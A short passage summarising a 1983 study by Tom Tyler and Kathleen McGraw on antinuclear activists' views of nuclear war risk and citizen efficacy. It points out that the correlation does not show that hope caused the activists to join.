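In 1983 Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared antinuclear activists with the general public. The activists thought nuclear war more likely and worried about it more, but they were also more confident that citizens could prevent it. Hope may have motivated them, but people may also become more confident after they join a campaign, so the comparison does not show that hope made them join.
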